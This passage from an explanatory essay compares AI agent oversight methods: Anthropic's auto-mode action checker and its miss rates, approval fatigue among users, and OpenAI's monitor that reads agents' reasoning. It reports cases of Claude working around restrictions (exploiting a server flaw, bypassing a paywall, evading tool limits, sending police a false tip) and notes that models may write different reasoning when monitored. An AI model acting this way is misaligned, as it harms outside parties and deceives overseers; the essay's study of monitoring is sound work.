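| Authorised actions | 22 | 89 | 20% |

Auto mode missed 81% of the unauthorised actions. More troubling, it blocked authorised actions just as often as unauthorised ones, so on these tasks a block gave no information about whether the user had authorised the action. Part of the problem was that auto mode exempts some kinds of action from the check, and these made up 37% of the actions. But the checker was no better at telling the two apart among the 160 actions it did examine, where it blocked about 30% of the unauthorised ones and 32% of the authorised ones.

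Ji and colleagues attribute the gap between their miss rate and Anthropic's to the different workload and don't see a contradiction. They also tested an early version of the checker, before the changes that Anthropic described in August. Their result still fits Anthropic's explanation of the checker's misses. If the checker tends to misjudge how far a user's consent extends, requests that leave this unclear should be the hardest for it.

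When a request is vague, nobody can say for certain which actions it authorised. In this study, another Claude model judged the actions and people checked its work, but people often can't settle the question either. In *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), three volunteers judged 106 actions by agents in a simulated office and answered "unsure" in 75 of their 318 ratings. There was no clear majority for 28 of the actions. For the other 78, the majority agreed with the official label in 72 cases, and in the remaining six it accepted an action that the benchmark counted as unauthorised. Some of the misses in such tests may therefore be actions that the user would have been happy with.

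The same volunteers mostly agreed on when an agent should have asked for clarification, including on 10 of the 13 tasks the benchmark had classed as ambiguous. It may be easier for a monitor to recognise an unclear request than to guess what it permits.

### Approval fatigue

Without auto mode, users had to approve each action themselves. Anthropic reported in March that users accepted 93% of requests, and in August it reported 97%. It attributes this to approval fatigue, in which people asked to approve too many things stop paying attention to them.

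A high approval rate doesn't by itself show that users approve requests without checking them carefully. If only one action in 1,000 is unauthorised, a perfectly careful user will approve 99.9% of actions. Anthropic points out that users reject 39% of Claude's plans but only 3% of its requests for permission. This suggests that people look harder at plans, but a user may also reject a plan because they prefer another way to solve the problem.

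An experiment that Anthropic commissioned gives better evidence. A research company hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one request for permission showed a clearly dangerous command. (The command never ran, whatever the tester chose.) Anthropic then put the same commands to auto mode. From its totals, the results divide as follows:

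| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers stopped 14% of the dangerous commands and auto mode stopped 89%. Asking a tester to approve whatever auto mode had allowed would have caught only six more.

Fatigue explains only part of this. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more requests, so even fresh testers approved about five out of six. They were working in an artificial environment with no code of their own to lose, and an engineer whose own database was at stake might read more carefully. The experiment measured only misses, and the published false-alarm rate comes from the March version and from different actions.

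Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model judged that 6.3% of the manually approved sessions contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode and may have used auto mode for different work, so the check might not account for the whole difference. All of these comparisons come from the company that sells the product.

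Too many requests can lead people to switch a monitor off. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks disabled, and 62% of users had at some point disabled them or told Claude to stop asking about a type of command.

If people do read plans more carefully, it would make sense for them to approve the plan and for software to check the individual actions. At the depot, the two owners could agree on the timetable and have a program check the daily arrivals and departures. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. The experiment suggests this will help only if the reviewers know what is at stake and don't have fifty other requests to deal with first.

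### Reading the agent's reasoning

OpenAI chose nearly the opposite design for the coding agents its staff use. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) describes a monitor, built on the company's GPT-5.4 Thinking model, that examines sessions after they end. It reads everything, including the agent's messages and the reasoning the agent wrote before acting. Within 30 minutes, it gives any suspicious session a category and a severity and passes the session to people to investigate.

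In five months, OpenAI's monitor covered tens of millions of sessions, more than 99.9% of the traffic. About 1,000 conversations triggered a moderate-severity alert, many of them from staff testing the system. No real conversation triggered the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for behaviour such as coherent scheming.

At most about one session in 20,000 therefore led to a moderate alert, so there were few enough alerts for people to review. If the rate had been 0.4%, the same as auto mode's false-alarm rate, reviewers would have had at least 80,000 sessions to read. Tarre doesn't report how many of the 1,000 alerts the reviewers upheld, so the share of false alarms is unknown.

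The miss rate is unknown too, as OpenAI acknowledges. The monitor flagged every incident employees had reported separately, and found others they hadn't. This is encouraging, but employees report only what they notice.

OpenAI's monitor uses the agent's reasoning as evidence, which auto mode does not. The agent writes this reasoning before it acts, usually to solve the task rather than to justify itself, so the reasoning can show what the agent knew. If the agent wrote that a restriction applied and then ignored it, a monitor can rule out an honest mistake. Private plans provided the same kind of evidence in the game experiments.

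In September 2026, Anthropic assessed several incidents from cybersecurity exercises in which Claude had been instructed to carry out attacks. One possible excuse was that the model believed it was in a simulation. Anthropic edited a transcript to make it clearer that the model was not in a simulation, then ran it again. Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm and still took offensive actions, which makes the excuse much weaker. Anthropic called the actions misaligned, even though it also found that Claude had never strayed from the exercises or tried to hide what it had done, and had sometimes tried to stop.

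An agent's reasoning has some of the same weaknesses as its explanations. It can contain the same rationalisations that Anthropic keeps from its checker, and a model that expects a monitor to read its reasoning might write something different. A monitor could limit the first problem by using the reasoning to raise alarms but never to cancel them. Visible reasoning may also become less useful over time, since the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening.

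Anthropic regards the two approaches as complementary. A check on actions can stop a model that hides its reasoning, and a monitor that reads the reasoning can catch a model whose actions look harmless. OpenAI's monitor can use the whole session to make its judgment but can't prevent the first harm, while auto mode has to decide before the outcome is known.

### Which workarounds a good reason could have excused

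Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes cases in which Claude acted on real websites and systems in ways nobody intended. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal, although some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. In most cases, Claude couldn't complete a task as given and worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

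Anthropic sorts the behaviour into four categories. The table adds who could have permitted each action and what might have excused it. These additions are judgements, because Anthropic left out many details to protect the organisations involved.

| What Claude did | Who could have permitted it | What could have excused it |
|---|---|---|
| Used a flaw in some software to run commands on a server | The server's owner | The owner had asked for a security test |
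| Submitted a sensitive form on a real website | The organisation that receives the forms | The organisation had agreed to receive test entries |
| Reached data that required a token or a fee | Whoever controls access to the data | The user had already paid for access |
| Got around limits in its own tool for fetching web pages | Whoever set the limits | They had told Claude that the limits didn't apply to this task |

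The excuses in the last column are all permissions. Needing the data to finish the task isn't included, because that need exists in almost every case of this sort and the data's owner has no reason to care about it. An emergency might have been different, as with the hospital order, but these were ordinary jobs such as searching the web, collecting data and filling in forms.

In three of the four categories, the permission also had to come from someone outside the conversation. A monitor that checks only whether the user authorised an action could approve something that the user had no right to authorise. Auto mode reduces this risk with fixed rules that, by default, block certain actions even if the user asks for them, such as sending secrets to outsiders.

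The data case shows why doing little harm to others isn't enough to justify an action. Kanchwala reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Paywall To Pull Georgia Vote-Count Data Without Authorisation* that Claude obtained total vote counts from the state of Georgia, which are publicly available but normally sold for a fee. It did not open or change any voter's registration record. The state was entitled to the fee and nobody had waived it, even though someone could reasonably call the action harmless. The same action might have been proper if the user had held a paid subscription, which a monitor could have checked with one question.

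The form case comes closest to being excusable. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that on 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was working through an automated test in which it had to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page concerned an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and had a form for sending tips to the police. According to Anthropic's account, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Claude was instructed not to log in, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, "but the instructions did not rule out form submissions".

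Claude could therefore have argued that it was allowed to submit forms, but that would excuse only a harmless entry in a harmless form. Claude wrote that it recalled seeing someone near the scene who matched the description, when it had seen nobody and the page contained no description. The police stood to lose by this and would not have accepted it if they had known the facts. Their system marked the tip as spam and nobody investigated it, but the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

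Anthropic has since turned off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring catches such behaviour reliably. This also restricts agents that would have behaved well, much as Green and Porter's price wars hurt firms that hadn't cheated. Restricting every agent makes more sense here than between A and B, because many copies of one model run at once and a fault in one is likely to exist in the rest.

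According to PyTorchKR's Korean summary of the report (2026), Anthropic thinks some of these failures might not have happened if the tasks had spelled out the targets, the permitted actions and the limits on network access. Anthropic adds that it can't rely on clear instructions alone, because people give agents ambiguous tasks every day. OpenAI also had an agent that was refused access to something and tried several ways around the refusal before it complied. Tarre reports that the developer's instructions had encouraged this behaviour, and that such incidents became less frequent but did not stop after OpenAI rewrote them.
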